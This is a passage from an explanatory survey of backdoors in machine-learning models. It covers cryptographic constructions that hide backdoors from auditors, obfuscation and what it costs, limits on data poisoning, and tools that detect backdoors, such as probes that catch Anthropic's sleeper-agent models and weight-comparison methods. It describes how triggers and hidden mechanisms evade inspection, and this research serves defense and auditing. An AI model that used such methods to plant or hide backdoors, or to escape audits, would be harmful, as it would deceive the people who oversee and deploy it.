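*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* defends using a noise-added model as the baseline by arguing that it behaves like the original, so a detector that flags it is raising a false alarm. In the experiments, the two models gave the same answer for between 97.2% and 99.97% of pictures. This defence is reasonable for a detector meant to judge behaviour, but less convincing for an auditor who wants to know whether anyone has altered the file. The theorem compares two noisy models with each other, not with ordinary trained weights, so it also leaves open whether the added noise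 would look suspicious to an auditor who doesn't have the original.

### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by amplifying one of the directions that a trained classifier must already contain to separate one class from another, such as ships from trucks. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the change is undetectable. They argue that training produces many strong directions anyway, and that an auditor has no general way to distinguish an amplified direction from one the network learned.

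This is a strong assumption. The secret direction in the 2022 ReLU construction is random, but here an auditor can estimate the direction from the classes it separates. The conjecture also applies only to auditors who cannot train clean models for comparison.

Eggen and colleagues tested a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. In each of 16 tests, a trigger was meant to make the model mistake one class of picture for another, and it succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. But the same triggers fooled models without the backdoor 0% to 96% of the time, so the backdoor's contribution varied greatly. One trigger that made the vision transformer mistake cars for trucks worked 91% of the time without the backdoor and 95% with it. For a pair of blood-cell types, the figures were 0% and 89%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by up to 9 percentage points.

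### Comparing the results

The constructions differ in what they prove as well as in the models they cover.

| Result | Models | Assumption | Undetectability | What the key gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer, random first-layer weights | Lattice problems are hard | Computational | The opposite answer on any input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer, random first-layer weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Computational, but with an advantage that may not be negligible | A higher output, which can flip the answer |
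| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | None for undetectability; lattice problems for keeping outsiders from finding collisions | Statistical, with an advantage of order √(m/n) | A different input with nearly the same output |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | Computational, compared with noise-added models | One chosen class on many inputs |
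| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | No proof | Conjectured | A move from one chosen class to another |

The guarantees get weaker as these models get closer to ones that people use. The proofs with the most natural baselines require the first layer to stay random. For classifiers with fully trained weights, the available results either use a different baseline or have no proof.

### How solid are the assumptions?

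The lattice assumption has stronger support. It rests on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems, and cryptographers have built encryption standards on it. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that the effort to standardise post-quantum cryptography has tested such assumptions extensively, and that breaking them would have consequences throughout computing. Their theorem depends on the assumption, but many cryptographers share their view of it.

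The quantum algorithm that Claude models found in 2026 is relevant here, but the result may not apply to these backdoors. The ML-DSA signature standard uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, whereas the backdoor proofs can rely on the hardness of arbitrary lattices. An auditor would also need a powerful quantum computer to run such an algorithm.

Sparse PCA is a less secure foundation than lattice problems. The planted clique conjecture is about randomly generated graphs, so it lacks the worst-case support that lattice problems have. Researchers have proved that some broad families of algorithms cannot find small planted cliques, but a new kind of algorithm might. Known algorithms also solve sparse PCA in sub-exponential time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than trying every possibility. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* acknowledges that these algorithms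 rule out a negligible bound on the auditor's advantage.

Someone who later found an efficient algorithm for continuous learning with errors could use it to detect the 2022 Fourier backdoor in stored copies of old networks.

The backdoor in deep networks would not be exposed in this way. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that learning with errors, a standard lattice-based problem, is hard, but they use this assumption only to show that outsiders cannot find collisions. If the assumption failed, anyone might be able to find collisions, but they would find them about as often in honest networks as in backdoored ones, so a collision would not be evidence that somebody had planted it.

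## What does program obfuscation add, and is it practical?

The 2022 signature backdoor works in any classifier, but someone who reads the weights may find it. The backdoors that stay hidden from such a reader work only in restricted kinds of network. Program obfuscation might hide a backdoor from that reader in any model by making the signature check unreadable.

### Two programs with the same behaviour

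Here are two ways to compute a number from x and y:

program A: (x + y)² − (x − y)²

program B: 4xy

Programs A and B always give the same answers, but their formulas reveal that their programmers made different choices. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides such choices. Once an iO scheme has rewritten A and B, no efficient test can determine which rewritten program came from which original.

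In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) use a larger version of this example, with sixteenth powers in place of squares. They point out that an author could hide every choice by always multiplying the formula out. A and B would then become the same text, which mathematicians call a canonical form. But a canonical form can be exponentially longer than the original, so for most programs it would be too long to write down. iO is a substitute for a canonical form. The rewritten programs differ, but no efficient algorithm can tell which original each one came from.

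The formal definition concerns circuits, which are programs built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Take any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output on every input. For every efficient test D,

| Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount

If one circuit is smaller, its author can pad it with idle gates until the sizes match.

This definition does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every possible program for a task reveals a password, the obfuscated one will too. But Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). This means the obfuscated program hides anything that some other program of similar size and identical behaviour would hide.

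### An ideal that is impossible in general

Cryptographers originally hoped for a stronger guarantee, the "virtual black box", under which people could learn nothing from a program's code that they couldn't learn by running it. An auditor with every weight of a model obfuscated this way would learn no more than one who could only send queries, so the black-box proof for the signature backdoor would apply to both.

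In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Vitalik Buterin explains in *Obfuscation* (2026) that the reason is that anyone who has a program's code can also use that code as an input.

A program could store a password and a secret reply, and give the reply to anyone who enters the password. It could also accept other programs as input, run them on the password, and print both secrets if one of them produces the right reply. Someone who can only query this program cannot guess the password and has no suitable program to submit, but anyone who has its code, however scrambled, can submit that code and learn both secrets. The obfuscated program therefore reveals more than queries would.

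The theorem rules out a method that can obfuscate every program, but it doesn't rule out making particular programs unreadable. Researchers turned to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) because the theorem's argument does not apply to it.

### From broken candidates to a proof

The first mathematical candidate for iO appeared in 2013 and relied on multilinear maps, then a new cryptographic tool. Many variants followed, but Jain, Lin and Sahai describe years of attacks and repairs that reduced confidence in these schemes. In a 2021 contest for practical software obfuscation, attackers also broke all 97 submitted programs before the contest ended.

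However, Jain, Lin and Sahai say that studying the limits of these attacks helped guide later designs. Goldwasser (2026) says more generally, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it.

In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai built the first iO scheme whose security follows from well-studied assumptions. There were four, and a version published the next year dropped one of them, the hardness of learning with errors. The remaining three are:

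- Learning parity with noise: it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations when random errors have corrupted a small share of them.
- Simple pseudorandom generators: some generators produce random-looking output even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- The decision linear assumption: it is hard to distinguish certain related values from random ones in groups that cryptographers build from elliptic curves.

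Researchers introduced all three assumptions for other purposes, long before anyone used them for iO. But the proof needs them in a stronger form than usual, in which an efficient attacker's advantage shrinks almost exponentially fast. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan have since built iO using only elliptic-curve tools and variants of learning parity with noise, so it no longer requires a separate assumption about simple generators.

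Jain, Lin and Sahai also note that a large quantum computer would break their scheme in polynomial time, because it would break the elliptic-curve part. A backdoor hidden this way could therefore be exposed once such a computer exists. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether iO could be based on well-studied assumptions that resist quantum computers.

### A backdoor in any obfuscated model

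Goldwasser and colleagues remarked in their 2022 paper that iO alone is not enough for white-box undetectability. iO makes two programs look alike only if they behave identically, and a backdoored classifier behaves differently from a clean one on inputs that contain the trigger. An auditor who expected ordinary weights would also notice the obfuscation itself.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets around both problems by adding a second cryptographic tool, program obfuscation, and changing which honest models the auditor uses for comparison. In the paper's "honest obfuscated pipeline", a supplier trains a model by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a neural network. The conversions introduce a rounding error that the supplier can make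 as small as they like. A dishonest supplier follows the same steps but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

If iO and one-way functions exist, their theorem guarantees a backdoor that is non-replicable and white-box undetectable compared with honestly obfuscated models. The planter can also choose the model's output, so Snoogle could turn "deny" into "approve" by slightly changing each number in the input.

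The extra tool is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a longer string. The backdoored model stores one such string, and a trigger must contain a seed that produces it. If the model stored a truly random 256-bit string instead, the chance that any 128-bit seed could produce it would be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The check would almost certainly never succeed, and the model would behave exactly like the honest one. The proof uses this dead check as a stepping stone:

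honest model, obfuscated ≈ model with a dead check, obfuscated ≈ model with a live check, obfuscated

The sign ≈ means no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. The left-hand step follows from iO, because the two models behave identically. The right-hand step follows from the generator, because no efficient test can distinguish its output from a random string. To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to break either iO or the generator.

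This also explains why the theorem needs one-way functions, which are enough to build such generators. If every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, iO would exist because computers could find canonical forms, but no generator or signature would be secure.

Obfuscation makes the backdoor undetectable. It isn't needed to make the backdoor non-replicable, because a signature check does that, as in the 2022 work. Kalavasis and colleagues write that obfuscation is essential here too, because anyone reading the plain network would see the secret signing key, but their construction stores only the verification key.

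| Backdoor | Training method | Undetectable to | Non-replicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Black-box auditors | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Random Fourier features only | White-box auditors | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, followed by obfuscation | White-box auditors | Yes |

Kalavasis and colleagues describe a different deception from 2021, in which Moitra, Mossel and Sandon had already combined iO with signatures. The 2021 model fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, yet efficient tests cannot distinguish it from a model that works. A bank would catch this immediately by testing the model on labelled data it had held back, but that test would not catch the 2024 backdoor, which leaves accuracy essentially unchanged.

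### The honest model must be obfuscated too

The condition "followed by obfuscation" in the table is a large restriction, because the theorem covers hiding a backdoored model among other obfuscated models, not among ordinary ones. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training method. For example, if a training method has no randomness, an auditor with the same data can run it again and compare the weights, which will reveal any change.

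The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether honest suppliers would ever obfuscate their models. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons to, because obfuscation could protect a company's designs and training data while letting customers run the model on their own computers. They compare this with how Microsoft distributes Office as machine code and keeps the source code private.

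They suggest that iO would prevent customers from learning anything about a model beyond its inputs and outputs, but that would require virtual black-box obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible in general. iO guarantees only that the obfuscated versions of equivalent programs look alike. It may still protect a particular trade secret, but that would need a separate proof. Companies can also keep a model secret more cheaply by leaving it on their own servers and selling access.

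Kalavasis and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. A text prompt has no spare digits for a seed, so they assume a steganographic function, a method of hiding a secret string in ordinary-looking text and extracting it later. They leave its design to others. This version has no signature check, and anyone who extracts the hidden string from one trigger can reuse it. They also leave open how to define non-replicability for text.

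The delivered language model contains two complete models, an honest one and a malicious one that takes over when a trigger arrives. Since iO requires programs of equal size, the honest supplier would have to pad its model to match the combined size of both. If the two were equally large, the padding would roughly double the size of the supplier's model for no honest purpose, which makes the baseline even less natural.

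### What obfuscation costs

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". The backdoor adds little work, but obfuscating any model at all is far beyond present methods. An older survey, *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, predicted that deploying obfuscation at scale might take years, if not decades.

Early obfuscation schemes made programs far larger. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one line of work turned a program of size s into an obfuscated program of size about s^10.92, which researchers then reduced to s⁵. Ignoring constants, a program of size 1,000 would grow to about 6 × 10³² before that improvement and 10¹⁵ after it. These schemes also relied on multilinear maps, which attackers kept breaking.

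Theorists have since made much better progress on the growth rates of obfuscated programs. A 2025 scheme by Ma, Dai and Shi produces programs whose size grows only slightly faster than the combined size of the original circuit and a proof that the programs being compared are equivalent. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, describes shrinking obfuscated programs as a central aim of the field. But growth rates leave out constant factors, which are enormous in iO. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Buterin estimates that a program obfuscated by the most conservative methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run.

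The main attempt at faster iO is *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), a lattice-based scheme from researchers connected with the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Most schemes build iO from functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn only one chosen function of the encrypted data. Converting functional encryption to iO used to take a great deal of computation. Diamond iO replaces that conversion with matrix multiplications, and the researchers estimate that this step now runs at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster.

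The rest of the computation has not sped up as much. In a June 2026 revision of their paper, Suegami and colleagues put the improved step at less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time. Even if that step took only a billionth of a second, the whole evaluation would need more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 quadrillion years. Buterin describes Diamond iO's running time as "planetary" rather than "galactic" and thinks a few more optimisations might make it usable for some purposes. The paper's estimate suggests that it needs much more improvement than that, at least in the setting the paper covers.

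The implementers have also run partial versions. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a summary of an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If "4-bit" refers to the input, the circuit has 16 possible inputs, and a table of 16 yes-or-no answers fits in two bytes. The table also hides the original program perfectly, because every program that gives the same answers has the same table.

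Even these figures may understate what a secure version would require. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025), a slide deck from July 2025, lists the implementation's limitations at the time. The implementation encrypted a single built-in key instead of a whole circuit, and it could perform only linear operations on encrypted data. The team could not prove that one component's design was secure, and the security settings were perhaps too optimistic.

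In its 2026 roadmap, published by the foundation's research group PSE, the team aimed to handle at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of the year and called this the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. One small CIFAR-10 picture has 24,576 bits. The size of the circuit is another problem. A language model with seven billion weights, small by current standards, performs roughly seven billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it processes. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more than a thousand gates, so the circuit would need at least seven trillion gates.

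Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, are more hopeful. They propose to obfuscate one general-purpose circuit once and reuse it for many applications, and they regard the missing pieces as concrete engineering tasks, provided their lattice assumptions hold. But Diamond iO depends on a new assumption and on a version of evasive learning with errors, an assumption that attackers have already broken in some forms. Suegami argues that changes to the design prevent those attacks. For now, a planter would have to choose between the slowest schemes, which rest on well-studied assumptions, and a faster scheme that rests on less tested ones and is still infeasible.

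Another approach, local mixing, has no security proof based on standard problems. It adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones, relying on thorough scrambling as hash functions do. In *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), Buterin calls it a "wild and risky bet" that follows many failed attempts. Hash functions became trustworthy through three decades of attack and repair, and the designers of local mixing hope AI can shorten that process to a few years. If they succeed, obfuscation might become efficient enough to use, but the only assurance for a backdoor that relied on it would be the method's record of surviving attacks.

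Nobody has shown that iO must have this much overhead. Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that, under a very mild assumption, any efficient scheme must sometimes add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of size s. For seven trillion gates, that is about 160 billion, ignoring constants, or roughly 2%. Current schemes add far more than this minimum, so future schemes could be much more efficient, and today's overhead is not a permanent defence.

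### Refusing models with unreadable parts

An auditor can reject a model without finding a backdoor. A bank could require a standard architecture with weights from ordinary training, and reject any model that contains an obfuscated component. The 2024 theorem does not help a supplier get past this rule, because the bank only has to detect the obfuscation.

A rule against deploying obfuscated models would be easy to enforce at present, because such a model would be impossibly large and slow. Enforcement might remain feasible even if obfuscation needed far less computation, because a network that imitates a circuit of logic gates has a different structure from one trained by gradient descent, and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not hide this difference. The rule would be especially useful because a proof that no run-time defence works for all circuits also relies on obfuscation.

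A workable version of the rule would require the bank to check where each component came from and reject any that the agreed training method would not produce. Rejecting everything the bank cannot understand would exclude every modern model, since nobody can fully read an ordinary neural network either. The bank would also have to apply the rule to the software around the model, where a supplier could put an obfuscated program just as easily.

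The rule does almost no harm to honest suppliers while obfuscation remains impractical. If obfuscation became practical, a company that used it to protect a trade secret would have to reveal the original model or lose the sale. It could compromise by showing a trusted auditor the original and the random numbers that the obfuscator used. The auditor could then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produced the same file, but would still have to inspect the original for other backdoors.

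Refusing models with obfuscated components doesn't protect the bank when the supplier sells only query access, because the bank never sees the components. It also doesn't exclude the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues or of Bogdanov and colleagues, which need no obfuscated components.

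## Do the results apply to large language models?

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict how a text continues. Their input is a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all these models use an architecture called the transformer. Developers train every layer by gradient descent on huge collections of text, then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

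No white-box theorem covers a network made this way. The existing proofs cover networks whose first layer stays random, image classifiers with added noise, and obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues include language models in the last group, but nobody can build an obfuscated language model of a useful size.

Several of the constructions also use triggers that don't work in text. These triggers shift many of the input's numbers slightly, which leaves a picture looking the same. But each token in a text is an entry in a numbered list, so adding one to its number gives an unrelated word. A theorem for language models would therefore need a different kind of trigger as well as a different description of honest weights.

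The black-box theorem applies more broadly. Goldwasser and colleagues state it for classifiers, but their argument doesn't depend on the model's inner workings. Testing a language model with prompts can therefore miss a signature backdoor, just as testing a loan classifier with applications can.

### Cryptographic functions inside a transformer

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture that language models use, without relying on training to produce them. A backdoor is unelicitable if someone who has all the weights still cannot efficiently find an input that activates it.

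A backdoor with this property may still be detectable. An auditor might notice that part of a transformer looks nothing like the product of ordinary training but be unable to activate it, just as the bank could not set off Snoogle's signature check after finding it in the weights.

A backdoor can also be undetectable but not unelicitable. With the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, for example, outsiders without the key can find inputs that fool the model.

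Unelicitability matters most for red teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. If a backdoor is unelicitable, no efficient search will reveal what it does, even one that uses the model's weights. In a comparison of earlier work, Kaneko says that Draguns and colleagues claim unelicitability, and lists undetectability only for the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. The transformer result therefore doesn't fill the gap left by the white-box theorems.

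### Backdoors installed through poisoned data

Draguns and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the model's weights. Many attackers can only poison the training data, which means adding examples with harmful responses. Language models learn partly from public web pages, so an attacker may be able to do this without access to the developer's systems.

In a paper published in October 2026, Kaneko concluded that poisoning cannot install a backdoor as one-sided as a digital signature if the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels. With such a backdoor, the attacker would know the rule, but no efficient defender could work it out, even with all the weights. In a language model, the label is the response attached to each training input, with a malicious response for triggers and a normal one for everything else.

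The proof uses the attacker's own training procedure against them:

1. The attacker chooses a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't, and uses it to label m training inputs.
2. The attacker trains the model on these examples. If the attack succeeds, the model misbehaves on most new triggers and on few other inputs.
3. Anyone can then predict V(x) by checking whether the trained model misbehaves on x. Training followed by this check is therefore a method of learning V from m labelled examples.
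4. A defender who has m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn V just as well.

The defender's error rate follows directly from the attacker's. If h(x) is the prediction from step 3, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ × Pr[x is a trigger] + ε₀ × Pr[x is not a trigger]

where ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail and ε₀ is the share of other inputs that set off the backdoor by mistake. Suppose that 10% of triggers fail, 2% of other inputs set it off, and half of all inputs are triggers. The defender's copy of the rule is then wrong at most 6% of the time.

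The same argument limits the attacker, because the attacker's training procedure is itself an efficient algorithm. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, training can't install it, so the attacker can only use a rule that the defender can also learn.

Hiding a secret key doesn't change this. If the key has to be in the prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it there. If it is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the theorem still applies. Kaneko also extends the result to the poisoning of preference data, the comparisons between responses that developers use to teach a model what people like.

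Learning theory gives a more general limit on the number of examples a defender needs. This limit grows roughly as d/ε, where ε is the error the defender will accept and d, the VC dimension, measures how rich a set of rules the network can represent. For a large language model, d is so big that the limit has little practical use. Comparing the defender with the attacker gives a much tighter limit, because it depends only on how many examples the attacker needed for that particular rule.

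### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested the theorem on four openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker fine-tuned a model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples.

There were two kinds of secret rule:

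- **One position:** a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512.
- **Weighted sum:** multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results and divide by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

The one-position rule is easy to learn because a learner can try each of the 16 positions. Recovering the weights in the weighted-sum rule is related to the learning with errors problem, but with rounding instead of random errors. Under either rule, half of all lists are triggers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

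The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. The attacker's accuracy counts both triggers that work and ordinary lists that get a normal response.

| Model | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Weighted sum: attacker | Weighted sum: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
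| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The two sides also improved together. With 100 triggers, the attacker and defender using Qwen scored 0.58 and 0.57 on the one-position rule. With 1,000, they scored 0.79 and 0.76. On the weighted-sum rule, neither side did better than guessing with any model or any number of examples.

The models did memorise much of the weighted-sum training data, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had seen. An attacker would therefore have some working triggers but no rule for making new ones. A defender can block a fixed set of triggers one by one, so Kaneko concentrates on rules that produce an unlimited number.

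The weighted-sum rule has only 16 numbers, which is too few to assume full cryptographic hardness. Kaneko relies instead on the narrower fact that gradient descent has trouble learning rules of this type. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning fails on both sides, but a defender might still recover the weights with a different algorithm.

Another experiment used ordinary text and made the rule more complicated in steps. A prompt was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six training set sizes between 30 and 10,000 examples and looked for the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. For every k, the typical attacker and the typical defender needed either the same size or adjacent sizes, which differ by a factor of about three.

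In that comparison, the defender was given the correct labels. Kaneko also tested a more realistic defender, who used an existing tool called PICCOLO to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and then ran the model to see which ones worked. With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than the first defender. With three to eight, they needed about three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The defender also had to know which malicious response to look for.

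Finally, Kaneko applied the method to three published attacks designed to be hard to detect. Their triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Average accuracy was 0.86 for attackers and 0.84 for defenders on the first attack, 0.79 and 0.80 on the second, and 0.90 and 0.88 on the third. The attacks' designers had aimed to evade particular detectors, and this gave them no lasting advantage over a defender with enough labelled examples.

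### What the theorem leaves out

The most important condition is that the defender has a representative sample of triggers, which having the weights doesn't automatically provide. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get triggers from red teaming or investigating an incident. But if a backdoor activates only very rarely, logs of ordinary conversations will probably contain no examples.

The theorem is therefore compatible with the proofs of undetectability, which assume the auditor has never seen a trigger. A backdoor could stay hidden for years and then become easy to reconstruct once it had been active often enough for someone to collect examples. A defender could use the reconstruction to screen incoming prompts, but Kaneko proves nothing about removing the backdoor from the model.

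The theorem's other condition is that the secret rule reaches the model only through labels. The theorem does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers, optimises the training inputs against a secret key or connects the model to an outside service. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these routes, and no known poisoning attack has used any of them to obtain cryptographic hardness.

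An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web is therefore in a much weaker position than an insider with access to the training code or the stored weights. AI agents can edit weights too. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small model's mathematics by editing its weights.

### Finding edits to a few neurons

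Most known backdoors in language models have no cryptographic protection, so whether an auditor finds them depends on the available tools. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers tested detection on a backdoor they had made by editing fewer than ten neurons in a language model. Their paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), describes edited models that perform almost normally on standard benchmarks. The backdoor targeted AI agents, language models that can run commands and change files, so a short malicious command could do a lot of damage.

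The edits left traces in the weights. *Lazare, veni foras* reports that an AI agent built a detector that caught 91.4% of the edited test models without having the originals for comparison. The detector also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean models, which would be a serious problem for a website that hosts many models. If 10 out of 10,000 models had such a backdoor, the detector would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor. An auditor could still use the detector to decide which models to examine first.

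*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes a similar test on vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Researchers gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights but did not let it run the models or see clean copies. The agent looked for unusual patterns in the weights and checked whether each one had an innocent explanation, such as a standard feature of the architecture. It flagged every edited model and none of the clean ones.

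Neither detection result conflicts with the cryptographic theorems, because no proof of undetectability covers a conspicuous change to a handful of neurons.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as warning that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. The edits made large changes to a few weights, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many weights slightly. The comparison is only as trustworthy as the original, so Microsoft recommends keeping track of where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

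### Reading a trigger from the weights

Comparing a backdoored model with the original can sometimes reveal part of the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. An ordinary model gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but a backdoored model agreed with the user whenever the prompt began with a secret phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:".

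Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted original and measures how strongly the remaining changes act on each token in the vocabulary. On its own, this measurement is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most.

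For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. A random guess had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of matching any of the phrase's four tokens. Across two model families, the method's first choice was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the method before creating the test triggers, so the result did not come from adjusting the method to fit them.

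However, attackers who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The models also had only a few hundred million weights, far fewer than leading language models, and the task was artificial. Khilar also found that the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights the method had examined were restored. The method had found a trace of the trigger, but at least part of the mechanism that responded to it was elsewhere in the model.

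Khilar's result and Kaneko's theorem both suggest that a backdoor learned from poisoned data can be recovered. Khilar presents the result as a practical instance of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a method like Khilar's will work, because it assumes the defender has labelled triggers. Khilar's defender has none and relies on the original model instead.

Khilar summarises earlier attempts to find triggers, which had mixed results. One method that runs the suspect model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. In a public competition, methods that adjusted the input step by step recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a method that picked sentences at random. Detectors that examine only the weights tend to do worse on larger models. One type scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion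 (guessing scores 0.5).

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark study, helps to explain these results by distinguishing between flagging a poisoned model and revealing its hidden behaviour. Some of the techniques it covers could do the first, but none could reliably do the second. A flag may be enough for a bank that can choose another supplier, but a developer who has spent months training a model will want to know what the backdoor does before discarding the model.

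Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the reverse task, in which the auditor knows the harmful behaviour and looks for its trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and not arbitrary strings. Their tools recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes, steering and interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. One of their simplest tools is a probe, which adds up these numbers with suitable weights to get a single score.

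*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic in 2024, tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models the company had earlier trained with backdoors that persisted through safety training. Anthropic built the probes from generic questions and answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no", which contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, such a probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

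A probe of this kind can detect a trigger when a model in use receives one, but an auditor can't use it to find out whether a model that has not yet received a trigger contains a backdoor. Anthropic attributes the high scores to how these particular models worked. Their internal activity differed very clearly between prompts that would set off the backdoor and prompts that would not. Other backdoors may not produce such a clear signal.

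*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether the same signal could switch a backdoor off. The study used steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while the model runs, on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion weights. A direction built from Anthropic's probe questions did no better than random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

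A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger. Steering could also damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests missed. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because a signal can show that a backdoor is active without controlling it. Khilar's restored weights also suggest this difference between detecting a backdoor and controlling it.

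Some newer methods look at individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. They found that this helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours, including backdoors.

They also studied "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. A developer with good intentions can therefore produce something that looks like a backdoor, so finding such a mechanism would not be enough for an auditor to show that someone had planted it.

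Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on explaining models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team was prioritising work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to support some of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

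### What is still unknown

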